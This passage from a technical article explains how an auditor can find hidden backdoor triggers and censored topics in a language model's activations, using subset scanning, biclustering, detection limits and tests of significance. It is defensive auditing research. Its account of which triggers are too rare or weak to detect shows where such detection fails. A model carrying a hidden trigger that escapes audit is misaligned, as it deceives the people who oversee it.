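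LAS alternates similarly, but with sums of activations. Each sort finds the exact optimum for its half of the problem, but the alternation can stop at a block that isn't the best overall. In McFowland and colleagues' tests on customs, hospital and network data, the search averaged fewer than three rounds per start, and 50 random starts were very likely to find a block close to the best.

For a rare trigger, it is better to start one search from each prompt's own most extreme units, as with LAS.

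### Why a high score can still be chance

The trigger's block scores 97 standard deviations at α = 0.05, which would be overwhelming evidence only if the block had been chosen in advance. The scan picks the highest-scoring of an enormous number of blocks. On a typical clean prompt, about 819 of the 16,384 units have p-values below 0.05 by chance. A block made of that prompt and those units scores √(819 × 0.95/0.05), or about 125, which is higher than the trigger's block. At α = 0.001, a typical clean prompt scores about 128 and the highest-scoring of 10,000 scores about 185, both well below the trigger's 359.

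Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, measured this effect on networks. They gave the nodes random p-values, so there was no real anomaly to find, but the highest-scoring connected group still scored between 131.7 and 2,677, depending on the network and its size. They used the Berk-Jones score, which multiplies N by a measure of how far the observed share of small p-values is from α. This score also favored large values of α and groups that included almost every small p-value in the network.

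The same bias would appear in the running example. One clean prompt gets a Berk-Jones score of about 5,700 at α = 0.5, while the trigger's block gets at most about 1,740 at any α. Wang, Neill and Chen correct for this bias by replacing α in the formula with the share of small p-values in the best group of the same size in clean data. They estimate that share from 200 random datasets.

McFowland and colleagues keep the score unchanged and calibrate the result by drawing many replica test sets from the clean data, running the complete scan on each, and comparing the real block's score with each replica's best score. An auditor should do this separately for each α, so that large values can't mask small ones.

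The replicas should consist of real prompts, because random p-values contain no topics. Suppose recipes make up 2% of both the reference and the test prompts, and 500 units have higher values on recipes than on any other prompt. A recipe's p-values on those units are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, so 5% of them fall below 0.001. Among 10,000 test prompts, the 200 recipes form a block with about 5,000 p-values below 0.001. The formula's expected count is 100, so the block scores 490. Comparing against reference data therefore weakens an ordinary topic's block but doesn't remove it.

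Replicas made of real prompts would contain the same recipes and show that 490 is normal, but they would also set the threshold above the trigger's 359. McFowland and colleagues avoid this problem by using a statistical model learned from clean data to rank how likely each value is given related attributes of the same record. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* (2018) likewise draws its replicas from a fitted model in which data points can depend on one another. Scans of neural networks have generally ranked raw activations, which ignores the dependence between units. An auditor can reduce this dependence by subtracting the broad patterns from both matrices before ranking.

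### A test on false statements

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applied subset scanning to two older language models, BERT (12 layers of 768 units) and OPT-6.7B (32 layers of 4,096 units). Each test set had 800 sentences about cities, 10% of them false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." The reference data were about 1,500 true sentences on the same subject. The researchers used the Higher Criticism score with α from 0.05 to 0.5 and averaged the results over ten test sets.

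The experiment compared two versions of the scan. The "low and high" version runs one scan for unusually low activations and another for unusually high ones, then combines the sentences that each flags. The "two-sided" version assigns small p-values to both extremes. It scans three times, removing the flagged sentences between scans. The comparison method was a classifier trained on 1,739 false and 1,688 true sentences about other subjects.

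In the table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the method flags.

| Model and layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | Classifier | 0.099 | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| | Two-sided | 0.114 | 0.631 | 0.563 |
| | Low and high | 0.091 | 0.610 | 0.685 |
| BERT, layer 12 | Classifier | 0.128 | 0.428 | 0.335 |
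| | Two-sided | 0.085 | 0.392 | 0.459 |
| | Low and high | 0.065 | 0.465 | 0.695 |
| OPT, layer 20 | Classifier | 0.330 | 0.742 | 0.225 |
| | Two-sided | 0.160 | 0.734 | 0.479 |
| | Low and high | 0.450 | 0.605 | 0.134 |
| OPT, layer 24 | Classifier | 0.274 | 0.752 | 0.275 |
| | Two-sided | 0.149 | 0.685 | 0.471 |
| | Low and high | 0.693 | 0.418 | 0.076 |

Random guessing would give a precision of 0.10, so no method worked on BERT. Rateike and colleagues conclude that BERT barely represents whether such statements are true. On OPT, the low-and-high scan was more precise than the classifier but missed more of the false sentences. The scan's precision at layer 24 varied widely across the test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

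The researchers describe the scan as comparable to the classifier. That is fair for OPT, and impressive for a method whose reference data included no false sentences. But the comparison favors the scan in one respect, because its reference sentences were about cities, unlike the classifier's training sentences.

The two-sided scan has low precision mostly because it is repeated. At layer 24 of OPT, the first pass alone had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.27. A second pass cut precision to 0.23, and a third cut it to 0.15. Rateike and colleagues chose three passes because that number worked best on labeled data, which an auditor won't have. For unlabeled data, they suggest stopping when the next block's score drops sharply.

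When half the sentences were false, the first pass found 25% of the false ones and the second found another 26%, with no false alarms. These similar percentages suggest that each pass isolated one kind of false sentence, perhaps with similar wording, rather than falsehood in general. That would help in finding triggers, which are narrow conditions, but it would make the study weaker evidence that the scan detects hallucination.

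Results on other material were worse. With 10% toxic or stereotyped sentences, precision was between about 0.08 and 0.20 for both models. With 50% stereotyped sentences, the low-and-high scan of OPT reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93. Triggered prompts make up only 0.2% of the running example, one-fiftieth of the smallest share in these tests. The range of α would also have been wrong for that example, because at 0.05 and above the trigger's block scores at most 97, which is lower than the scores of single clean prompts.

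### Shifts in both directions

Rateike and colleagues scanned for both low and high values because false sentences lowered the values of some units in OPT and raised those of others. When half the sentences were false, the two scans selected almost entirely different units.

When a trigger raises some units and lowers others, scanning each direction separately and combining the flagged sentences afterward weakens the signal. If the trigger in the running example raised 15 of its units and lowered the other 15, each one-sided scan would cover only half of the block and give it a score of about 254 at α = 0.001. A two-sided p-value, which is twice the smaller of the low and high p-values, keeps the block together and gives a score of about 298. Adding a negated copy of every column, as for the block searches, keeps the full score of 359 and is the better choice unless memory is short.

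### Generated images and altered audio

Researchers at IBM and their collaborators used subset scanning on image and speech networks before the work on language models. The usual measure in these studies is AUC, the probability that anomalous material scores higher than normal material, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021) looked for computer-generated images among real ones. They scanned networks that had learned to tell the two apart, and used 5,000 real images as reference data in most experiments. In one layer, precision fell from 0.94 when half the images were generated faces to 0.48 when 10% were, while recall stayed at 0.90 or above.

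Scanning images as a group sometimes worked much better than scanning them individually. In one layer of a network for edited faces, group scanning gave an AUC of 0.997 when 20% of the images were edited, compared with 0.351 for individual scanning. For generated handwritten digits, individual scanning did better in one layer, with an AUC of 0.956 compared with 0.781 for groups containing 30% generated images. The researchers recommend scanning images individually when 10% or fewer are generated. An auditor would therefore benefit from recording each prompt's own score as well, since a strong trigger may stand out without grouping.

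In speech recognizers, scan results depended heavily on the layer. Akinwande, Cintas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, scanned recordings one at a time for tiny alterations designed to make a recognizer transcribe the wrong words. On one dataset, the AUC was 0.982 in the best layer and 0.038 in another layer of the same network. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the altered recordings looked consistently less extreme than the clean ones, so a scan for high activations ranked them backward. An auditor who doesn't know the right layer has to scan several, and should run the clean replicas through each one.

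### What the reference data should contain

The choice of reference data determines which differences the scan can find. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, scanned the last layer of Llama 3 8B for statements that fit each of 14 personas, such as a political conservative or a moral nihilist. When the reference data were statements that didn't fit the same persona, precision ranged from 0.77 to nearly 1. When they were statements from related personas, precision fell to 0.47 for conservatives and 0.42 for agreeable people, though it stayed above 0.95 for moral nihilists and opponents of LGBTQ rights.

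Shared units may explain part of the drop. The five ethical personas had 719 of the layer's 4,096 units in common, and each had only 15 to 57 units that none of the others used. Near misses are a similarly demanding reference for a trigger that depends on meaning, because along with most of the topic's block, they cancel any part of the trigger's block that shares the topic's units.

Rateike and colleagues assume that the reference data contain no anomalies, which an auditor can't guarantee. A little contamination has a limited effect on the score, though. If 20 of 10,000 reference prompts contain the trigger, the cutoff for α = 0.001 on each raised unit rises from 3.09 to about 3.4, and the score of the trigger's block falls from 359 to about 260. An auditor with no separate reference data could even rank a corpus against itself. McFowland and colleagues allow the equivalent in their method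 when anomalies are very rare.

Contamination is much worse for calibration. Replicas drawn from those 10,000 prompts would contain about 20 triggered prompts each, so they would have the same block as the test data, and the block's score would look normal. A general corpus is safe for calibrating a search for a secret phrase, which it almost certainly lacks, but not a search for censored topics, which any broad corpus includes. For censored topics, a second model can supply the reference values if it doesn't censor the same ones.

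Inputs that are harmless but unusual cause the opposite error. Suppose 50 test prompts are in Finnish, the reference has no Finnish, and the language raises 300 units by 3 standard deviations. Their block scores about 1,800 at α = 0.001, five times the trigger's score. Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, deliberately used this sensitivity to novelty. They modified image generators by switching on units that are normally quiet, and scanned for the images that people had judged creative. For images of clothing, the AUC was 0.96 when 10% of the group were creative, compared with 0.60 for scanning images one at a time. The scan ranked these harmless images high only because they were unusual.

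The auditor can limit such false alarms by drawing the test and reference prompts from the same sources and splitting them at random where possible. Prompts included only to set off a trigger, such as random codes or the suspect model's own generations, need reference prompts of the same kind. If the scan finds a harmless block, removing its units and scanning again is better than removing its prompts, since some of the Finnish prompts, for example, might also contain the trigger.

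## How large and how strong a trigger group must be

Some triggers are too rare or too weak for any search to find. Statisticians have worked out these limits for an idealized matrix like the one in the running example. Its entries, for N prompts and M units, are independent standard normal noise, except that the mean is higher by a in a hidden block of k prompts by l units. In the example, N is 10,000, M is 16,384, k is 20, l is 30 and a is 3.

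### The detection boundary

Butucea and Ingster (2013), in *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix*, derived the smallest shift that any test can reliably detect, however long the test takes to run. It is the smaller of two quantities (with natural logarithms):

- √(NM) / (kl)
- √( 2 log(N/k)/l + 2 log(M/l)/k )

The first comes from a test that adds up the whole matrix. The noise in that total has a standard deviation of √(NM), or 12,800, and the trigger's block adds 600a, so a must reach 21.3 to move the total by one standard deviation. This test is useless for small blocks but very sensitive to large, faint ones. For example, a topic that raises 2,000 units by half a standard deviation on 2,000 prompts moves the total by 156 standard deviations.

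The second quantity comes from a scan test, which adds up the entries of every k by l block and keeps the highest total. Dividing a block's total by √(kl) gives its score, which is a standard normal number if the block is pure noise. The highest of G standard normal numbers is at most about √(2 log G). The running example has about 4 × 10^155 possible blocks of 20 by 30, so this limit is 26.8. The trigger's block has a score of 24.5a, which is higher than the score of any noise block once a exceeds 1.09. Butucea and Ingster's formula, which approximates the number of blocks, gives a threshold of 1.02. With 5 triggered prompts instead of 20, the threshold is 1.74 by the formula and 1.85 by the exact count.

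A shift of 3 is well above all of these limits. When SAE features miss half of the triggered prompts, the average shift falls to 1.5. Butucea and Ingster point out that only the block's total matters, so an uneven block can be treated as an even one with the same average. An average shift of 1.5 is still enough with 20 triggered prompts, but not with 5.

The auditor doesn't know k and l in advance, but this matters little. Butucea and Ingster's version for unknown sizes uses a slightly higher threshold, which raises the limit in the example from 1.09 to 1.12.

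The change from undetectable to obvious is abrupt. In the example, the scan test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to about 0.45 at a shift of 1.1, less than 0.01 at 1.2 and about two in a million at 1.3. *Sharp Minimax Risks and Phase Transitions in Sparse Submatrix Detection* (Goswami and Mukherjee, 2026) proves for square matrices that no test's error can fall at a substantially faster rate above the boundary. Below the boundary, even the best test does little better than guessing as the matrix grows, so an auditor there needs different data rather than a better algorithm.

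Butucea and Ingster's proof that no test can do better assumes that k log(N/k) and l log(M/l) are of similar size. These quantities are 124 and 189 for the 20 by 30 block, but 38 and 189 for a 5 by 30 block. *Minimax optimal submatrix detection* (Knight and Chhor, 2026) removes this restriction and gives a formula for blocks of any shape. The formula leaves a constant factor unspecified, so it can compare blocks but can't supply a cutoff. By this formula, going from 20 triggered prompts to 5 multiplies the required shift by about 1.6, close to the 1.7 from the older formula.

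Knight and Chhor also found that the older tests are far from the best for some block shapes. When a block has many prompts and few units, summing each unit's activations over all the prompts and looking for outliers can work better. For example, if a censored topic covers 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts and raises a unit by 0.5 on each, the unit's mean rises by 0.05, which is five times its chance variation. This method requires reference data, because standardizing a unit's activations by their own mean would remove this shift.

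### The computational gap

Nobody can check 4 × 10^155 blocks. Knight and Chhor's tests can search over sets of prompts alone, but there are still 8 × 10^17 sets of five prompts. In *Computational Barriers in Minimax Submatrix Detection*, Ma and Wu (2015) studied whether a fast algorithm could do as well as the scan for a k by k block in a p by p matrix. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of p.

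Whether a test can detect the block depends on the size of the shift. If the shift is below the detection boundary, no test works. If it is large enough, a fast test works. Between these lies a computational gap, where the scan would detect the block but a fast test could do so only by also solving a problem that most researchers think is intractable. The gap exists when the block's side k is smaller than about p^(2/3), where p is the side of the matrix. For larger blocks, adding up the whole matrix is fast and close to optimal. The running example is roughly comparable to a block of side 24 in a matrix of side 12,800. Since 12,800^(2/3) is about 547, a block of this size is well within the range where the gap exists.

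They used the planted clique problem, which takes a random graph where each pair of n points is joined with probability 1/2, then joins k of the points all to one another. In a table with 1 for each joined pair and −1 for every other pair, those k points form a block of ones. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026), an exhaustive search can find a clique slightly larger than 2 log₂ n, or about 27 points when n is 10,000. The best nearly linear-time method the paper cites needs about 0.61√n, or 61 points. Slower methods reach smaller multiples of √n, but no known fast algorithm finds cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n.

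The planted clique conjecture is that no such algorithm exists. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, showed that most versions of it are equivalent, including those about detecting the clique and those about finding its members. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, base part of an encryption scheme on it. The evidence for the conjecture is that several broad families of algorithms provably fail, but this doesn't prove that all algorithms do. Cook (2026) recounts in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that a different hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, is false.

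Ma and Wu's result describes what happens as matrices grow, and it ignores constant and logarithmic factors. An auditor therefore can't use it to determine whether a shift of 1.5 or 3 can feasibly be detected in a matrix of a particular size. Knight and Chhor also note that this result and its successors cover only square blocks in square matrices, but expect a similar gap for other shapes.

The gap may not matter for small matrices. Butucea and Ingster tested their scan on 200 by 200 and 500 by 500 matrices, replacing the exhaustive search with the alternating search from LAS, run from 10,000 random starts. The smallest shifts they detected were very close to the theoretical boundary. The running example has over 600 times as many entries as the larger matrix, and random starts rarely come near its block.

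Singular value decomposition is fast at any size but needs a much stronger signal. The block on its own has a singular value of a√(kl), and it begins to affect the leading singular vectors only when this exceeds (NM)^(1/4). For an n × n matrix, this threshold is √n, which matches what Kunisky and Mao give for detecting a clique from the largest eigenvalue. In the running example, the block's singular value is 3 × √600, or about 73, which is below the threshold of 113. The shift would have to rise from 3 to at least 4.6.

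### Starting from one triggered prompt

Starting a search from each prompt's own highest units, as suggested for LAS, works much better at a shift of 3. If the search uses every unit above 3, it starts from about 15 trigger units and 22 false ones for a triggered prompt. Over these 37 units, the other triggered prompts stand out by 15 × 3/√37, or about 7.4 standard deviations.

Trying all 10,000 prompts as starting points requires about 100 million comparisons between prompts, and the largest result due to chance is around 5.6 standard deviations. Even one other triggered prompt would therefore usually be visible. The method depends mainly on the number of trigger units and the size of the shift, and needs only a few triggered prompts.

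At a shift of 1.5, the same method fails. Only about 2 trigger units exceed the cutoff of 3, still alongside 22 false ones, and the other triggered prompts stand out by 0.6 standard deviations, or 0.7 with the best cutoff. This is an example of the computational gap, because the block would be overwhelming evidence if the auditor found it. It would score 36.7, and the chance that any of the 4 × 10^155 noise blocks scores that high is below 10^-139. Seeding from a single prompt starts to work at a shift of about 2.5, where the other triggered prompts stand out by 4.1 standard deviations.

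Missing activations hurt this method less than a uniformly weak signal does. If the shift is 3 but each trigger unit responds on only half of the triggered prompts, the average is the same as for a uniform shift of 1.5. But the other triggered prompts stand out by about 2.1 standard deviations instead of 0.6, because the units that do respond are still easy to see.

An auditor with more computing time can start from several prompts at once. Kunisky and Mao describe the same strategy for cliques, where algorithms try many small "seed sets" in the hope that one lies entirely inside the clique. Averaging s triggered prompts reduces the noise by a factor of √s. In the running example with a shift of 1.5, the results are:

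| Prompts in the seed set | Random sets tried per fully triggered one | How far other triggered prompts stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| 2 | 260,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 150 million | 2.7 |
| 4 | 86 billion | 3.7 |

Searching sets of three is probably enough, since later rounds can build on a partly correct group. This would take about 5 × 10^13 additions, or a few hours on an ordinary computer. Sets of four would take about 700 times as long.

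The search takes far less computation if the auditor collects prompts in groups that are likely to share a trigger. Each group of ten, like those of Haselhorst and colleagues, can serve as a seed set. If the 20 triggered prompts formed two such groups, there would be only 1,000 groups to try. At a shift of 1.5, averaging one triggered group would reveal about 29 of the 30 trigger units, and the prompts in the other group would stand out by 6 standard deviations. The same approach works for secret strings if the auditor puts each candidate prefix in front of ten different questions, though harmless prefixes will produce blocks too.

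### Collecting prompts and choosing units

The second quantity in the boundary formula has two parts. The first, 2 log(N/k)/l, reflects the difficulty of locating the triggered prompts and shrinks with more trigger units. The second, 2 log(M/l)/k, reflects the difficulty of locating the units and shrinks with more triggered prompts. With 5 triggered prompts and 30 trigger units, the second part makes up 83% of the total, so collecting more triggered prompts helps more. Doubling the triggered prompts would lower the required shift from 1.74 to 1.31, while doubling the trigger units would lower it only to 1.58.

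The next table gives the approximate shift that each method needs when the trigger moves 30 units.

| Triggered prompts among 10,000 | Scanning every block | Seeding from one prompt | Singular value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.74 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Of the two practical methods, seeding works better for rare triggers. Singular value decomposition works better once there are around 70 triggered prompts, so it is more suited to censored topics than to secret phrases.

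Extra clean prompts do little harm. If the corpus grew to 100,000 prompts but still contained only 20 triggered ones, the scan's limit would rise from 1.02 to 1.09, and seeding would work almost as well as before. The auditor can therefore include many prompts in the hope that a few contain the trigger. Only singular value decomposition would be much affected, as its limit would rise from 4.6 to 8.2.

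Removing irrelevant units helps the fast search much more than it helps the scan. Suppose the auditor can reduce the 16,384 units to 2,000 without losing any of the trigger's 30. The scan's limit, by exact count, falls only from 1.09 to 0.99. But when the fast search is seeded from one prompt at a shift of 2, the other triggered prompts rise from 1.8 to 3.9 standard deviations above the clean ones, provided the auditor also lowers the cutoff from 3 to 2. Searching one layer at a time has this effect if most of the trigger's units are in the same layer. If they are spread evenly over eight layers, each search includes only about four of them and will probably fail.

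By contrast, adding a negated copy of every column is nearly free, since it raises the scan's limit only from 1.09 to 1.12.

Increasing the shift itself is often the most effective step. In the running example, a raw shift of 1 is below the boundary. Subtracting a second model's activations, when they correlate at 0.95 with the suspect's, raises the shift to about 3.2, which a search from single prompts can find in seconds or minutes.

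### Why real activations are harder

All these limits assume that the noise is normally distributed and that units vary independently. Real activations violate both assumptions, which usually makes the auditor's task harder.

Correlation between units weakens the seeded search. If the 37 units have an average correlation of 0.05 with one another, the variance of their total is 2.8 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, and the other triggered prompts stand out by 4.4 standard deviations instead of 7.4. At an average correlation of 0.2, they stand out by only 2.6 standard deviations. Correcting a significance test for correlated units is a separate problem.

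The units that are high on a real prompt are especially likely to be related to each other. If a triggered prompt asks for a recipe, most of its highest units may be recipe units, and the search will then lead to other recipes. This is another reason to subtract broad patterns first. Placing the suspected trigger in prompts on many different subjects also helps, because the trigger's units are then the only ones the prompts share.

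Heavy-tailed noise makes the largest entries of the matrix less useful as starting points. With normal noise, about three entries in the running example exceed 5.5 by chance, and the trigger's block adds about four more. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails at the same variance, about 34,000 entries exceed 5.5 by chance. A triggered prompt then has about 117 false units above 3 instead of 22, and the other triggered prompts stand out by 3.9 standard deviations.

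Converting each column to normal ranks restores the shape of the distribution but doesn't recover the lost signal. A value of 3 is less unusual in Laplace noise than in normal noise, so its rank corresponds to a normal value of only about 2.4. Butucea and Ingster extend their boundary to some other noise distributions, but Goswami and Mukherjee leave open how quickly errors fall when the noise isn't normal.

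The auditor can measure the combined effect by adding artificial blocks to the real matrix. Repeating this with blocks of 5, 10 and 20 prompts and shifts from 1 to 4 would show the weakest block that the search finds in, say, nine trials out of ten. If the search then finds nothing in the original matrix, the auditor can rule out only triggers at least that large and strong, and only if the corpus contained enough prompts with the trigger.

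## Testing whether a bicluster is more than chance

When a search returns a block, the auditor needs to know whether noise alone could have produced it. A search compares so many blocks that the best one looks impressive even in a matrix of pure noise.

Sun and Nobel (2010), in *On the maximal size of Large-Average and ANOVA-fit Submatrices*, worked out how impressive. In an n by n matrix of independent standard normal noise, the largest square block with an average of at least τ has a side of about

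(4/τ²) × [ln n − ln((4/τ²) ln n) + 1]

A square matrix with as many entries as the running example would have n = 12,800 rows and columns. By this formula, noise alone would produce a block of about 27 by 27 with an average of 1. If the auditor had picked that block in advance, its average would be 27 standard deviations above zero. Fast searches usually miss the best block, but Gamarnik and Li's formula for the average they reach suggests about 0.84 for a block of this size, which is still 23 standard deviations above zero.

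### The LAS score

LAS, the search for large average submatrices, corrects for this by counting the blocks. For a block of k prompts by l units with average τ, in a matrix of N prompts by M units, Shabalin and colleagues define the score

S = −ln[ C(N,k) × C(M,l) × Φ(−τ√(kl)) ]

Φ(−x) is the chance that a standard normal number exceeds x, so the last factor is the chance that one particular block of noise has an average of τ or more. There are C(N,k) ways to choose k prompts from N and C(M,l) ways to choose l units from M, so the product of the two is the number of possible blocks of that size. Multiplying the chance for one block by the number of blocks is the Bonferroni correction, and it gives an upper limit on the probability that noise contains any such block. A positive score means that this limit is below 1.

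The score therefore rewards a high average and subtracts a penalty for the number of possible blocks. For a 20-by-30 block in the running example, the penalty is ln C(10,000, 20) + ln C(16,384, 30) = 141.9 + 216.4, or about 358.

| Average of the block | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 304 | −54 |
| 1.1 | 367 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 680 | 321 |
| 3.0 | 2,705 | 2,347 |

A block with an average of 1.0 fails the test, although that average is 24 standard deviations above zero. The chance that noise contains a block with an average of at least 1.1 is at most e^−9, or about 1 in 8,000. The trigger's block has an average of 3, so it passes easily.

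Shabalin and colleagues show that the penalty can also be interpreted in terms of data compression. Specifying which 20 prompts and 30 units belong to the block takes 517 bits. Subtracting the block's average from its entries leaves smaller values, which take fewer bits to record. This saves about 433 bits if the average is 1 and 3,895 bits if it is 3, so only the block with an average of 3 shortens the total description.

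The penalty covers only blocks of one size. If the auditor tries all 10,000 sizes up to 100 by 100, the penalty has to grow by ln 10,000, or about 9.2. That is enough to cancel the score of the block with an average of 1.1.

Scores on real data are very large. In the breast cancer data, the first bicluster that LAS found scored 12,883, and blocks from ordinary clustering scored up to 6,316. A probability as small as e^−12,883 mainly shows that gene activity isn't independent normal noise, which biologists already knew.

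### Correlated units and heavy tails

The score treats all 600 entries of the block as independent. If the prompts are independent but the units have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the block's average is

[1 + (l − 1)ρ] / (kl)

With 30 units and ρ = 0.1, the numerator is 1 + 2.9 = 3.9. The variance is therefore 3.9 times the value used in the score, and the standard deviation is about twice as large. A block then needs an average of about 2.1 to pass, compared with 1.09 for independent units.

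This adjustment is somewhat too strict because it treats every possible set of 30 units as equally correlated, whereas most sets in a real network would be nearly uncorrelated. The next table compares this assumption with a case where only one group of 30 units has an average correlation of 0.1 and everything else is independent. The last column gives the average that the 20 highest of 10,000 clean prompts reach on that group by chance.

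| Average correlation | Variance multiplied by | Average needed if every set is correlated | Average reached by chance in one correlated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 1.51 |
| 0.34 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 1.91 |

At a correlation of 0.1, one such group is enough to produce a false positive, because its chance average of 1.14 is above the uncorrected threshold of 1.09. A network whose units respond to thousands of ordinary text features will have many such groups.

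The last row uses 0.34, the average correlation that Shabalin and colleagues measured between genes within the LAS biclusters from the breast cancer data. The average in the whole matrix was 0.00. At 0.34, even the trigger's shift of 3 would fail the strict threshold. But part of that correlation comes from the biclusters themselves, because raising a group of genes together in some samples makes them correlate. A rare trigger adds little correlation in this way, only about 0.02 between its units in the running example.

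Prompts can be correlated too, especially if the auditor generated them in groups. If the 20 prompts and the 30 units each have an average correlation of 0.1, and the two effects multiply, the variance grows by a factor of 2.9 × 3.9, or about 11.

Heavy tails also cause false positives. Shabalin and colleagues warn that outliers can produce highly significant blocks with very few rows or columns. In Laplace noise, the largest entry of a matrix the size of the running example is typically around 13 standard deviations. As a block of one prompt by one unit, that entry has a penalty of only 19 and a score of about 68. Their initial logarithmic transformation largely solved this problem in their data, and the transformed values fitted a normal distribution very well. But the transformation also weakens real effects. In normal noise, it reduces a trigger's shift of 3 to about 2.2 standard deviations.

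### Shuffled matrices

The auditor can avoid assuming a distribution by comparing the real matrix with shuffled copies, in which any bicluster is due to chance. Usually, the auditor shuffles each column separately, which assigns each unit's values to random prompts. The auditor makes many shuffled copies, runs the complete search on each and records its best score. If the real matrix scores higher than all 999 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1/1,000. With the search seeded from every prompt, this takes about 2 × 10^13 additions, or a few hours of computing.

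Shuffling keeps each unit's distribution, including its outliers and how rarely it fires, so it handles heavy tails well. But it destroys all correlation between units. Recipe units that rise together in the real matrix will rise on unrelated prompts in every shuffled matrix, so the recipe block will be highly significant.

Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve (2014) explain in *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* that p-values are usually larger when the null model preserves more of the real data's structure, so a null model that is too simple produces false positives. Their example is a long series of coin tosses that starts with many heads. Shuffling single tosses assumes that the tosses are independent, while shuffling them in pairs preserves some of any correlation between neighbors. If neighboring tosses tend to match, long runs of heads are more common than independence would predict,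 and shuffling pairs correctly gives a larger p-value. The rule can fail when correlations are negative, but they find that positive correlations are much more common in real data.

A block that fails the column shuffle will usually fail a more realistic test too, so an auditor can save work by running the shuffle first and discarding the blocks that fail. The remaining blocks still need a stricter test.

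At the other extreme, shuffling whole rows only reorders the prompts, so every bicluster survives and every p-value is 1. A useful compromise is to shuffle each column only among prompts on the same subject. Recipes then keep their high values on recipe units, so the recipe block also appears in the shuffled matrices and no longer looks significant. A trigger that occurs in prompts on many subjects still stands out, because shuffling breaks up its block. But if the trigger is itself a subject, as in censorship, and that subject is labeled, its block survives the shuffling and the test won't detect it.

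### Simulated matrices with the same correlations

The auditor can also simulate noise that is correlated in the same way as the real units. One way is to subtract each column's mean, multiply the matrix on the left by a 10,000 by 10,000 table of random normal numbers, and divide by 100. Each simulated prompt is then a random mixture of all the real ones, and the simulated units have, on average, the same variances and correlations as the real units. Simulating one matrix this way takes about 1.6 × 10^12 multiplications, which is far more computation than the search itself but still practical.

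This corrects the false positives from correlated noise. But it doesn't reproduce ordinary topics, because mixing turns an on-off pattern into a bell curve. Suppose recipes make up 2% of the prompts and raise 500 units by 3 standard deviations. In the real matrix, the 200 recipe prompts average about 3 on those units. In a simulated matrix, recipes contribute a smooth component with a standard deviation of 0.42, and the 20 highest prompts average about 1.3. The recipe block is therefore still significant, which is the correct result for a test against noise because recipes do affect those units together.

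The trigger's own block also contributes to the correlations that the simulation copies, but the effect is small. It raises the average of the 20 highest simulated prompts on the trigger's units from about 0.6 to about 0.7, compared with 3 in the real matrix.

### BSig and counting tests

BSig, a method by Henriques and Madeira, replaces simulation with a formula. Alexandre, Costa and Henriques (2023), in *TriSig*, extend it to three-dimensional data and explain how it works:

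1. Estimate p, the probability that a single row shows the bicluster's pattern by chance.
2. Use the binomial distribution to find the probability that at least as many rows as the bicluster contains would show the pattern.
3. If the columns have the same distribution, multiply by the number of column sets of that size.
4. Correct for having tested many patterns.

For step 4 they suggest the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns that pass. The *BSig* toolbox covers most patterns that biclustering algorithms look for, including constant, additive, order-preserving and plaid, and allows noise and missing values.

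For example, suppose each SAE feature fires independently on 1% of 10,000 prompts, and the pattern is that five particular features all fire. Each prompt then has the pattern with probability p = 0.01^5 = 10^−10, so the expected number of matching prompts is 10^−6. After correcting for the roughly 10^19 ways to choose five features from 16,384, three matching prompts could easily occur by chance, but four have a probability of about 4 × 10^−7. *An exact test for significance of clusters in binary data* (2021) similarly tests a set of features using the number of samples that have all of them and how often each feature occurs.

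The result depends on p, the probability that a prompt shows the whole combination by chance. Multiplying the features' separate probabilities assumes independence, so five recipe features that fire together on 50 prompts will seem extremely unlikely to do so by chance. Alexandre and colleagues therefore also allow p to be the frequency of the whole combination. They recommend this kind of assumption for genes, because many genes in the same biological pathway are active together. The frequency has to come from reference data, because measuring it in the matrix under test is circular. A combination found on 20 of 10,000 prompts would have a frequency of 0.002, so the expected number would also be 20, and no combination could ever be significant.

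Their calculations also show that a small change in the null model can matter a lot. One example is a pattern of three variables at two times, in data with 1,000 observations of 50 variables at 50 times, where each variable can take five values. If the two times must be consecutive, 8 matching observations are enough for significance. If they can be any two of the 50, 99 are needed, because the pattern has many more opportunities to appear by chance.

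### Conditioning on the search

Selective inference corrects for the search in a different way. Lee, Sun and Taylor, in *Evaluating the statistical significance of biclusters* (2015), start from the fact that the algorithm reported this block because it beat the alternatives. For a search that returns the block with the largest total, this means that the total is at least as large as that of every other block of the same size. Those conditions set a lower limit on what the reported total could have been. If s is the block's total in standard deviations and v is the lower limit in the same units, the p-value is

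Φ(−s) / Φ(−v)

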